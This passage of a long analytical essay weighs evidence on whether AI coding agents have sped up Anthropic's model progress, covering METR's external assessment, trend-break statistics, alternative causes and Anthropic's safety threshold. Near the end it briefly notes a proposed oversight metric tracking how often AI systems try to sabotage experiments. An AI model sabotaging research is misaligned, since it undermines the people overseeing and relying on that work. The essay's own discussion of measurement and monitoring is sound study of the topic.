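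Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase than this, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level. For length to explain the later rise to 8 times, AI's code would have to have become much longer for the same work within a few months, and he has not noticed that.

Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, neither of which they would have done by hand. The models partly account for this by giving each extra piece of code less value than the last, but they also assume that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. That assumption is wrong for anyone who codes because it has become fun or because managers can see how much code they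 produce.

This weakens the argument against fixed proportions in particular. An eightfold increase in code contradicts that model only if all the code serves a purpose. If three-quarters of it is surplus, the amount of useful code has only doubled, which is consistent with an uplift of at most 2.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, made a similar objection to a draft. He argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. He thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but that Kwa had read too much into a single metric.

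The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters as much as the quality of the code. Kwa puts this share at 50%, roughly the median guess of the people he asked. The table shows the Cobb–Douglas uplift for other shares.

| Real increase in code | Coding was 30% of the work | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (every line counts) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times (code 1.83 times as long) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
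| 2.7 times (1.5 times as long, half of little value) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

An uplift above 2 is less certain than the agreement between Kwa's models suggests. If coding was only 30% of the work, the uplift is below 2 even if every line of code counts.

Another problem, raised by commenters on Kwa's analysis, is that Anthropic also sells software, so much of the new code may go into products such as Claude Code, where it brings in customers but does little for research. One programmer said that agents let his team test more product ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before. Another reader suggested an easy way to measure wordiness, which is to have AI delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does, then compare how much of each remains.

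Kwa's estimate of 2.8 assumes that AI helps only with code. A 1.3-fold gain on other work would raise it to 3.2. OpenAI's interviews suggest that AI is starting to help with this other work, but only to a limited extent. Its researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for the later model in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex proposed a change.

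Kwa concludes that coding agents probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. That seems a little high given the doubts about what the code is for, but a productivity multiplier of 1.5 to 3 in spring 2026 would fit most of the evidence apart from the Slack polls. Models have improved since then, so the multiplier may be higher now.

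## Whether the overall rate of progress has risen

If AI makes researchers two or three times as productive, the models they build should improve faster. Test scores are more direct evidence of faster improvement than surveys, because they don't depend on how productive anyone feels. METR's assessment of Anthropic used scores that almost nobody outside the company had seen, including those of three unreleased models.

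### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Sam McCandlish said in the statement printed by ETV Bharat that Anthropic began arranging the assessment earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it.

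thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. Besides benchmark scores, this included the history of how efficiently Anthropic's training methods used compute and data, the compute spent on each kind of training, headcount, code output, spending on agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. They covered a wide range of topics, agreed in advance, that excluded the most sensitive ones.

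METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know the most at the company about measuring acceleration. The researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR says that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic denied a few of its requests, according to The Indian Express. METR could therefore have missed evidence that its two main contacts didn't think to share.

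Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it could publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. The public version, which lacks most of its best evidence, includes a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss. But some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report's opening.

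METR has ties to the companies it studies. It discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its own research and engineering. It is hard to say which way these ties, or the Anthropic job offer that one co-author declined, would bias the result. A company about to sell shares might want an outsider to confirm that it is progressing quickly, but METR's conclusion contradicted what Anthropic had told the public in August.

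### How METR estimated the change

METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and the redacted evidence, METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

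Most of the METR staff on the project share this view, though some disagreements remain. They had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends partly on how fast compute grows. METR, as quoted by uncutnews.ch, said that some other input would therefore probably have to grow remarkably fast.

In its simplest form, a calculation like METR's fits two straight lines that meet at a break date *T*:

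*C*(*t*) = *a* + *b*(*t* − *T*) before the break, and

*C*(*t*) = *a* + *r* × *b*(*t* − *T*) after it.

Here *C* is a model's score, *t* is its date, *a* is the level at the break, *b* is the old rate of progress and *r* is the factor by which the rate changes. A computer finds the values that bring the lines closest to the models' actual scores. If the old rate was 15 points a year and *r* is 1.9, the new rate is 28.5 points a year.

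The estimated speedup can depend heavily on the break date when few models come after it. In the spring of 2026, only Claude Mythos Preview stood well above Anthropic's old trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the slopes that Anthropic calculated. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it sped up by a factor of 4.28. But Mythos came only about two months after Opus 4.6, so the second figure mostly measures the jump between two models. The article's title is based on that figure, since two months at 4.28 times the old rate equals about 8.6 months of earlier progress.

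The spring figure of 1.86 is almost the same as METR's 1.9, but METR had much better evidence because it had scores for three unreleased models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also had scores for an unreleased model from 2022.

Adding later models makes the slope more precise because the data then cover more time. Only three models came after the break, in November, February and April, so a small error in any of their scores could change the slope a lot. Adding equally noisy scores from July, September and October would make the slope about 2.7 times as precise. The real improvement was smaller because Anthropic also released other models during those months. According to thezvi, the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

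The comparison has to use the same kind of date for released and unreleased models. If companies usually released a model two months after training it, and an analyst used release dates for the old models but training dates for the new ones, a year's progress would seem to take ten months. That would inflate the ratio by a factor of 1.2, far too little to explain 1.9 by itself.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks and without certain models, and that almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old rate. This makes it unlikely that the result comes from one odd benchmark or one unusually good model. But these checks would not detect a problem that affected most of the scores at once, such as Anthropic starting to train its models harder for this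 kind of test in late 2025.

The index also changes. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for earlier launches, and all the published values shifted slightly, according to AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. If errors on different evaluations are independent, a score based on 11 of them is about 1.5 times as noisy as one based on 25. The extra noise matters more when comparing two neighboring models than when fitting a trend over several years.

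### A jump or a steeper line

Toby Ord arrived at his estimate of 1.4 times by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from a larger training run. A single line fitted through such a jump would be steep even if progress before and after it was slower.

Anthropic's figures from the spring suggest a jump of roughly the size Ord needs. They put Mythos 5.8 AECI points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, which had been rising at 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of that trend. METR's estimate of 1.9 implies about 11 months of extra progress over a full year, and Mythos could account for nearly half of that. Without those five months of progress, the ratio would be about 1.5, close to Ord's figure. This is only a rough check, because the AECI has changed since then.

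Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos, is also evidence for a one-time jump. If Anthropic's methods had suddenly become much better that spring, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, but it was only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. Mythos is larger than the Opus models. Todd inferred from its price that it might be about five times as large, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

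The table shows what each reading predicts. All three rows assume an old rate of 15 points a year and the same total gain from October 2025 to October 2026, with Mythos arriving halfway through.

| Reading | October to April | Jump at Mythos | April to October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress 1.9 times as fast, no jump | 14 points | None | 14 points | 28.5 points |
| Progress 1.4 times as fast, with a jump | 10.5 points | 7.5 points | 10.5 points | 28.5 points |
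| No change in rate, only a jump | 7.5 points | 13.5 points | 7.5 points | 28.5 points |

The readings differ most in how much progress they predict after Mythos, and the three unreleased models are the best evidence for that period. If the rate had not changed, Anthropic's best model in October would have been only 7.5 points ahead of Mythos. As Mowshowitz noted, the internal scores rule this out, but they are compatible with a smaller jump followed by a faster trend, as in dprkay's redrawn chart.

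Ord's figure of 1.4 is outside METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval measures uncertainty in the slope assuming there was no jump. It can't be used to test whether there was one, so it doesn't count against Ord's figure. METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 includes 1.4.

A stronger reply to Ord is that Anthropic also increased its training compute between 2024 and 2025, which helped produce the old rate of about 15 points a year. Removing the effect of larger training runs from only the later period makes the ratio too low. Ord's adjustment is right only to the extent that the increase in compute for Mythos was unusually large. If it was, Anthropic may also have brought forward some later gains, and progress could slow until compute catches up.

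Buck Shlegeris replied that the redacted evidence mattered more to METR than the benchmark scores did, but this doesn't show that Ord has misread the scores. On the public evidence alone, a ratio between 1.4 and 1.9 is a reasonable estimate, and a ratio of 1 is hard to defend.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Forecasters were arguing about Mythos months before METR's report. In the spring, Todd considered four explanations for its high scores. The scores could have been a fluke, partly because Anthropic had been behind on the index and might just have caught up. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount. AI might have begun to learn general skills that would keep speeding up progress on long tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible.

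He was puzzled that Mythos seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index but seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's. He guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks. A commenter pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's scores, which Ramez Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was therefore well above the trend for Claude models but close to the trend for the industry, as one would expect if Anthropic was catching up.

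Todd had heard that Anthropic set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the converted estimate for Mythos, about 161, a little too high. A lower score would put Mythos even closer to the industry's trend. But Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful, according to *Claude Mythos #3*.

METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers fits the idea of catching up. But Anthropic could be catching up and also have nearly doubled its pace. Imagine that its best model starts the year 8 points behind a rival's, and that the rival keeps gaining 15 points a year while Anthropic gains 28.5. Anthropic takes the lead after about seven months. Over the whole year, the best score in the industry rises by

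28.5 − 8 = 20.5 points,

or 1.4 times the old rate, even though the rival has not sped up at all.

In that example, the best score rises 1.9 times as fast as before once Anthropic is ahead, provided Anthropic keeps up its pace. If it was moving quickly because it could copy what others had worked out, it will probably slow down after taking the lead. The all-developer figure of 1.4 is therefore more reliable as a description of the past year than as a forecast for the next one.

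Rodriguez says Karthik Tadepalli's test of METR's result, which used public data, convinced him. Public scores are a useful check because Anthropic does not choose the benchmarks. But they don't cover Models 2 to 4, so they are much less useful for deciding whether progress was faster after Mythos than before it.

METR says its estimate might also be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had been gaining 15 points a year when 18 would have been normal, a later rate of 28.5 would be 1.9 times its own earlier rate but only 1.6 times the normal one. An Associated Press story republished by NewsBreak describes the problem differently, saying that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. In that case, part of the measured acceleration never happened, whereas if the earlier progress really was slow, the acceleration was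 real but partly a return to normal.

### The rest of the industry

OpenAI's figures show much less change. Progress on its internal index runs at 16.4 points a year, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Some of that difference may come from the choice of benchmarks, since the two indexes use different tests. The small difference is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion that its rate of progress had increased only a little.

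AI progress across the industry had already sped up before October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several kinds of curve to four measures of progress since 2023 and tests how well each curve predicts scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

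Two straight lines fit those three measures best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fit individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

This complicates METR's comparison, because its baseline runs from March 2024, before the first reasoning models, to October 2025, when they were common. The baseline may therefore average a slow period and a fast one, so a real speed-up from 2024 could make a later one look larger. In a hypothetical example, if Anthropic gained 10 points a year in the first half of the baseline and 20 in the second, the average would be 15. A later rate of 28.5 would be 1.9 times that average, but only 1.4 times the rate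 in the second half.

Todd's favorite measure of progress is revenue, because he considers it the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. This might not be a real acceleration, he explained, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined growth rises as the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. For example, if a company with $10 billion in revenue grows 3.5 times a year and one with $1 billion grows 10 times, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year and 4.9 times in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up.

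Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year or slow toward OpenAI's rate. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47% in the third quarter, a pace that would multiply it by 4.7 in a year. This is much closer to OpenAI's old pace, though revenue for the quarter was still about 12 times as high as a year earlier.

As another test, Todd used Mythos's AECI score to predict its 80% time horizon. He predicted about 6 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours. That was still a large step, at around twice the previous best, but Mythos had looked more advanced on Anthropic's index than it did on METR's tasks.

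### Tasks that are easy to check

The AECI's focus on checkable tasks could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Developers can use the same kind of task in reinforcement learning, so progress may have sped up most on those tasks.

The models' advantage on checkable tasks could explain the change in slope only if it started growing faster around October 2025. If models had always improved twice as fast on checkable tasks as on messy ones, progress on both would have sped up by the same factor. A sudden expansion of reinforcement learning in late 2025 could have widened the gap. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration at that time.

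Data from real work can't yet show whether the overall rate of progress has risen. OpenAI's figures for its researchers' own tasks start in January 2026, three months after the supposed break, so they can't be used to compare the rates before and after it. METR says its own estimate might be too low, and one reason it gives is evidence that some of Anthropic's growth rates have recently increased further.

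### Whether "twice as fast" means anything

All these ratios assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. Lewis argued in *General capability* (2026), three months before METR's report, that no measure of AI has this property. A temperature rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, whereas benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

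Lewis compares the index with IQ, whose points come from statistical conventions rather than from any natural unit of intelligence. A model that scores 88% on a typical benchmark is 3 units more capable than one that scores 27% only because the formula uses a logistic curve to convert scores into capability. On that curve, the step from 88% to 98% is nearly as large as the step from 50% to 88%, but on a curve based on the normal distribution it is only three-quarters as large. Using the normal distribution would therefore make progress near the top of a benchmark look slower.

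Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem because it changes the broad picture little. A more serious one is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Designers also build new benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time. If these cover a narrower range of ability than the formula allows for, models may seem to improve quickly as they cross it. Without the assumption of a common shape, the data give little more than a ranking. Lewis therefore thinks the index and METR's time horizons may both show an acceleration in 2024 because they share a flaw, rather than because progress sped up.

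Whether progress appears to have sped up depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 115 in October 2024, 130 a year later and 160 the year after that. Its rate of progress has doubled, from 15 points a year to 30. If the same three models are instead labeled level 1, level 2 and level 3, their order is unchanged but progress is steady. Time horizons also depend on the choice of scale. Measured in hours, Opus 4.6's gain of nearly 7 hours over Opus 4.5 was larger than all earlier progress combined, but hardly anyone believes that its capabilities improved that much.

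This is a good reason not to read "two years of progress in one" as a physical speed. METR's finding is still meaningful, because the same scale had given Anthropic a nearly straight line for years. For the sharp bend at October 2025 to be an artifact of the scale, the scale would have to be distorted at just the level Anthropic's models had reached by then. That distortion should also have made other developers' progress seem to speed up as their models passed the same level, yet OpenAI found only a small change on its own index. A distorted scale alone would not explain that contrast, though the use of different benchmarks could explain part of it.

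Another way to define a speed-up is by the time AI saves in reaching a given level of progress, which requires ranking the levels but not assigning them numbers. If Anthropic reached a certain level in October 2026 and would have taken until October 2027 without AI, then AI saved it a year. However, nobody can observe when Anthropic would have reached that level without AI.

### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

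The exact ratio matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. Rodriguez reports that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The policy applies whether Anthropic observes such a speed-up or only expects one.

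In the spring, Anthropic thought it was far from this point. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the uplift it was then observing, according to Redwood Research. With staff reporting an uplift of about 4 times, that meant around 40 times. Greenblatt was very skeptical and thought that 40 times would yield much more than a doubling. His rule of thumb agrees, since it gives a research speed of

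40^0.55 ≈ 7.6.

By October, staff reported an uplift of about 12 times, less than a third of what Anthropic had estimated in the spring would be needed to double the rate of progress. Yet METR judged that the rate had already doubled. Unless METR is wrong about the doubling or its cause, Anthropic's estimate was much too high.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 and that its models had not reached the threshold. METR reviewed the public report, a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

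Although 1.97 is less than 2, the estimate METR published in November had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are too imprecise to distinguish the two. Readers of the August report could easily have taken "less than a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. This was METR's second criticism of one of these reports in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

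The threshold's scope is also debatable. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought after reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. But if the policy counts only acceleration due to AI, Anthropic came close to the threshold in October without quite reaching it. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, so a doubling of the overall rate would include an AI contribution of around 1.8 times.

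Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It said it was still evaluating the implications. Five days earlier, McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress. The filing triggers the policy without giving a ratio, so Anthropic did not have to say whether its measured speed-up was above or below 2.

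## Whether AI caused the rise

Anthropic's policy threshold depends on the cause of a speed-up as well as its size. A securities filing that Dean Ball quotes in *Iron Makes Iron* describes the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic could also have sped up by scaling its training runs faster, buying more compute for experiments, hiring researchers, finding better data or making one big discovery. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, according to Rodriguez.

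### What the 80% estimate means

If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra progress equals 0.9 times the old rate. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, and all other causes together supply 0.18. Without AI's part, progress would run at 1.18 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, as Toby Ord estimates, the same share gives an AI multiplier of 1.4 / 1.08 ≈ 1.3. The table shows the multiplier for other combinations.

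| Acceleration | AI's share is 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration. Its share of all current progress is smaller, at 0.72 of 1.9, or 38%, in the first example. "Without AI" here means with no more AI help than Anthropic had between March 2024 and October 2025, when its researchers were already using some.

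The estimate applies only to October 2026, not to the year before it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and The Indian Express reports that METR believes AI's contribution has grown over time. If AI's share rose steadily from 20% to 80% over the year, it would have averaged 50%, and AI would have accounted for between five and six of the roughly 11 months of extra progress.

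### Training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs have kept getting bigger, but that alone cannot raise the rate of progress. If compute quadrupled every year both before and after October 2025, the bigger runs would add about as many points to the index each year as before.

This finding is hard to reconcile with a simple model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), where the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Under this model, horizons would grow half as fast if compute did, and progress could double in speed only if compute growth did too. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts.

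The model counts compute for experiments as well as training, so it could still be right if Anthropic's experiments grew much faster than its training runs. It also assumes that better software alone can't cause runaway progress, so it is a poor test of whether AI is now speeding up research.

Outsiders don't know how much compute was used to train Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt speculated that it took around 10²⁷ operations, and Forecasting AI Futures notes that this is about what the long-run trend would predict. The run could still have been unusually large by Anthropic's standards. METR had the company's actual figures, so its confidence should count for more than Greenblatt's estimate.

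### Experiments, hiring and data

METR has been less definite in public about the other inputs. It says it saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would hold Anthropic back, but that doesn't show whether a larger supply helped cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring or a large amount of new data may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

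A rough calculation shows how much these inputs would have to grow. Take Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with its exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, and suppose that half of progress normally comes from better software and half from larger training runs. To make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, software research then has to go 2.8 times as fast:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9.

The table gives the necessary rise in each input, over and above its usual growth.

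| Input | For progress 1.4 times as fast | For progress 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, or their productivity | 2.9 times | 6.5 times |
| Compute for experiments | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| Both together | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

Hiring alone is a poor explanation for a near-doubling, because Anthropic would need 6.5 times as many equally good researchers as its usual growth would have given it. A mixture of causes is much more plausible, especially if Ord is right about the size of the acceleration. A company with 1.8 times as many researchers as expected, and 1.8 times as much compute for their experiments, would reach an acceleration of 1.4 times without any new help from AI.

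The rule also provides a check on METR's 80%. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, software research would be 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast and overall progress about 1.18 times as fast. METR's estimate leaves room for only about that much overall speedup from all causes other than AI combined. If experiment compute more than doubled relative to trend, METR has probably given AI too much credit, unless compute matters less than Greenblatt thinks.

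According to thezvi, METR saw which staff members were behind which gains, as well as the headcount, so it could have noticed if a few new hires had produced most of the gains.

The effect of better data is harder to separate from the effect of AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI-generated data is becoming more important in AI research. If Claude writes thousands of practice problems that improve its successor, both the data and Claude contributed to the improvement.

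### The case for spending

Imas and Garicano, the economists Naam cites, attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Ball reports a similar objection from skeptics of METR's report, who observed that Anthropic's capabilities seem to depend on even faster growth in capital spending on compute.

Spending that grows faster than capabilities is weak evidence by itself. On an index like Anthropic's, steady gains have accompanied exponential growth in compute for years, so spending would outpace scores even if nothing had sped up. The objection holds only if spending grew substantially faster after October 2025 than before.

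Economists usually test such claims with growth accounting. They multiply the growth of each input by an estimate of how much that input matters, subtract the total from output growth, and attribute the remainder to higher productivity. For AI research, the result depends heavily on how they treat the cost of running agents.

For example, suppose Anthropic spends five times as much on running Claude for research, and a better Claude does three times as much useful work per dollar. The agents then do 15 times as much work. An economist who counts the spending as an ordinary input would attribute

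ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 59%

of the increase to money and 41% to better models. Someone who asks how much slower Anthropic would be without agents would attribute all of it to AI. METR's 80% answers something closer to the second question, so a finding that spending explains much of the acceleration doesn't necessarily contradict it. The two conflict only if most of the extra money went on things other than agents, such as salaries and experiments.

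Better models also bring in more revenue, and Todd points out that this pays for more compute, which helps to build the next model. If Claude's sales paid for more compute for experiments, AI indirectly caused the resulting gains. But METR's 80% would leave out this effect, because it refers to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

### One research breakthrough

The history of reasoning models suggests that one big research breakthrough can make later improvements easier to find for a year or more. Epoch AI found that these models brought a steeper trend as well as a one-off jump. Rodriguez instead treats a breakthrough much like hiring and data, as something that could start a speed-up but not sustain it. AI assistance is unlikely to have been the main cause of the speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024, because METR's first trial found that AI tools were still slowing down experienced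 programmers in early 2025.

Even in hindsight, it's hard to say what caused it. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers let models use more compute on each problem, relied more on reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. Someone looking for a single breakthrough at Anthropic in late 2025 could easily face the same difficulty.

In April 2026, Anthropic credited human research with the gains it could identify behind Mythos, the largest jump of the period. The researchers it interviewed had worked with an earlier, less capable generation of models. Forecasting AI Futures quotes Anthropic as calling this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. External reviewers received more information.

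Anthropic had some reason to prefer this explanation, since crediting AI would have brought the company closer to its own threshold. But the explanation is plausible, because models that could do little research on their own are unlikely to have made the main discoveries behind Mythos, although they may have saved their users some time.

METR's 80% can still be right, because Anthropic built its October models with help from much better agents than the researchers behind Mythos had. But if progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate all year, as a straight line through the scores implies, the contribution from other causes must have shrunk by as much as AI's grew, which would be quite a coincidence. With AI's share of the speedup rising from 20% to 80%, the other causes' contribution would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.18 times the old rate.

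A jump followed by a steeper trend does not require such a coincidence. Human research and a larger training run could have caused the jump at Mythos, and AI could have caused the faster progress afterwards. When dprkay allowed for a jump in METR's chart, the trend after it was 1.63 times as steep as the trend before. If AI caused all of that increase, its multiplier is about 1.6, as in the example above. If it caused 80%, the multiplier is 1.63 / 1.13 ≈ 1.4. There are too few models to choose between a jump and a steady line with much confidence, but the estimate of AI's effect in October 2026 is fairly similar either way.

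### Timing

Some of METR's public argument that AI caused the rise is based on timing. Rodriguez writes that the speed-up seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

The start of the acceleration is actually the hardest part for AI to explain. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of only 1.25 times for a model from September 2025. Even if that had applied to all of their research, it would have made research only

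1.25^0.55 ≈ 1.13

times as fast. New methods also take time to reach a finished model, so the models Anthropic released in November owed little to agents that had become useful in October. The timing fits METR's view that other causes were important at first better than it fits the idea that AI bent the curve on its own.

Later changes are stronger evidence that AI caused the rise. Between early and late 2026, Claude took on much more of Anthropic's research, and METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further. If AI is the main cause, progress should speed up as agents get better, whereas the effect of a single discovery would usually fade.

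### Assistance and autonomous work

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The 80% estimate therefore depends on assistance having a large effect.

The rule of thumb used above gives a rough idea of how large. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and the other causes account for 1.18, AI has to make software research about 2.1 times as fast. With experiment compute unchanged, this requires an uplift to labor of

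2.06^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.7.

For an acceleration of 1.4 times, the same calculation gives an uplift of about 2.2. Most of the evidence from the spring, apart from staff polls, fits an uplift of 1.5 to 3, so 2.2 is plausible, while 3.7 would require agents to have become much more useful by October. They probably did, since the uplift staff reported rose from about 4 times to 12. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

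Judging by Anthropic's own figures, autonomous work can't account for most of this. Claude led almost none of the company's research early in 2026 and about 26% by August. If that freed people from 26% of their work and took no time to supervise, they could do 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much of everything else. To reach an uplift of 3.7, AI would also have to make them 2.7 times as fast at the other 74%. Claude probably also leads some work that nobody would have done by hand, which frees no one's time.

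### Who had the ideas

OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic said much the same about Mythos. This is good evidence that AI was not yet setting the direction of research at either company in any important way.

The fact that people came up with the ideas is weak evidence that people caused the speed-up. A researcher might have plenty of ideas, of which one in 20 works, and have time to test 20 every three months. With agents to write the code and run the experiments, the researcher could test 60 in the same period and find three that work. All three ideas would come from a person, but two of the discoveries would not happen that quarter without AI.

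Crediting an idea to whoever proposed it can also understate AI's role in shaping it, because researchers remember the idea they started with better than the variations an agent ruled out. It can overstate AI's role if an agent proposes something its user would soon have tried anyway. Interviews about past discoveries can't easily show which error is more common.

### OpenAI as a comparison

If heavy use of AI nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have a similar effect at other companies whose researchers use agents as much. OpenAI's researchers use them heavily, but OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress.

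OpenAI may have started using agents heavily later than Anthropic did. Its researchers' use of agents rose more than tenfold between May and October 2026, whereas Anthropic's code output was already several times its old level in the first quarter. If faster research takes several months to show up in a finished model, much of the effect at OpenAI would not have appeared yet. If OpenAI's rate of progress stays nearly flat over its next few models despite so much agent use, causes specific to Anthropic will look more important than METR thinks.

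### Data that could separate the causes

Even Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who can see the redacted evidence, writes that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. According to uncutnews.ch, METR also says one of the main limitations of its analysis is that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Several concern human oversight, including one on how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The table lists six that could help separate the causes of faster progress, with a limitation of each.

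| Metric | What it could show | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Whether progress comes from better methods or bigger training runs | Doesn't show whether people or AI found the methods |
| How a company divides its compute between research activities | Whether experiments or agents received much more | Doesn't show how useful the extra compute was |
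| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether hiring could explain the change | AI can itself change how well people perform |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor | Also rises when training runs get bigger |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Whether agents free time for ideas or fill it with review | Raises privacy concerns |
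| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | How much AI helps with particular tasks | Hard to compare over time, because people's skills differ |

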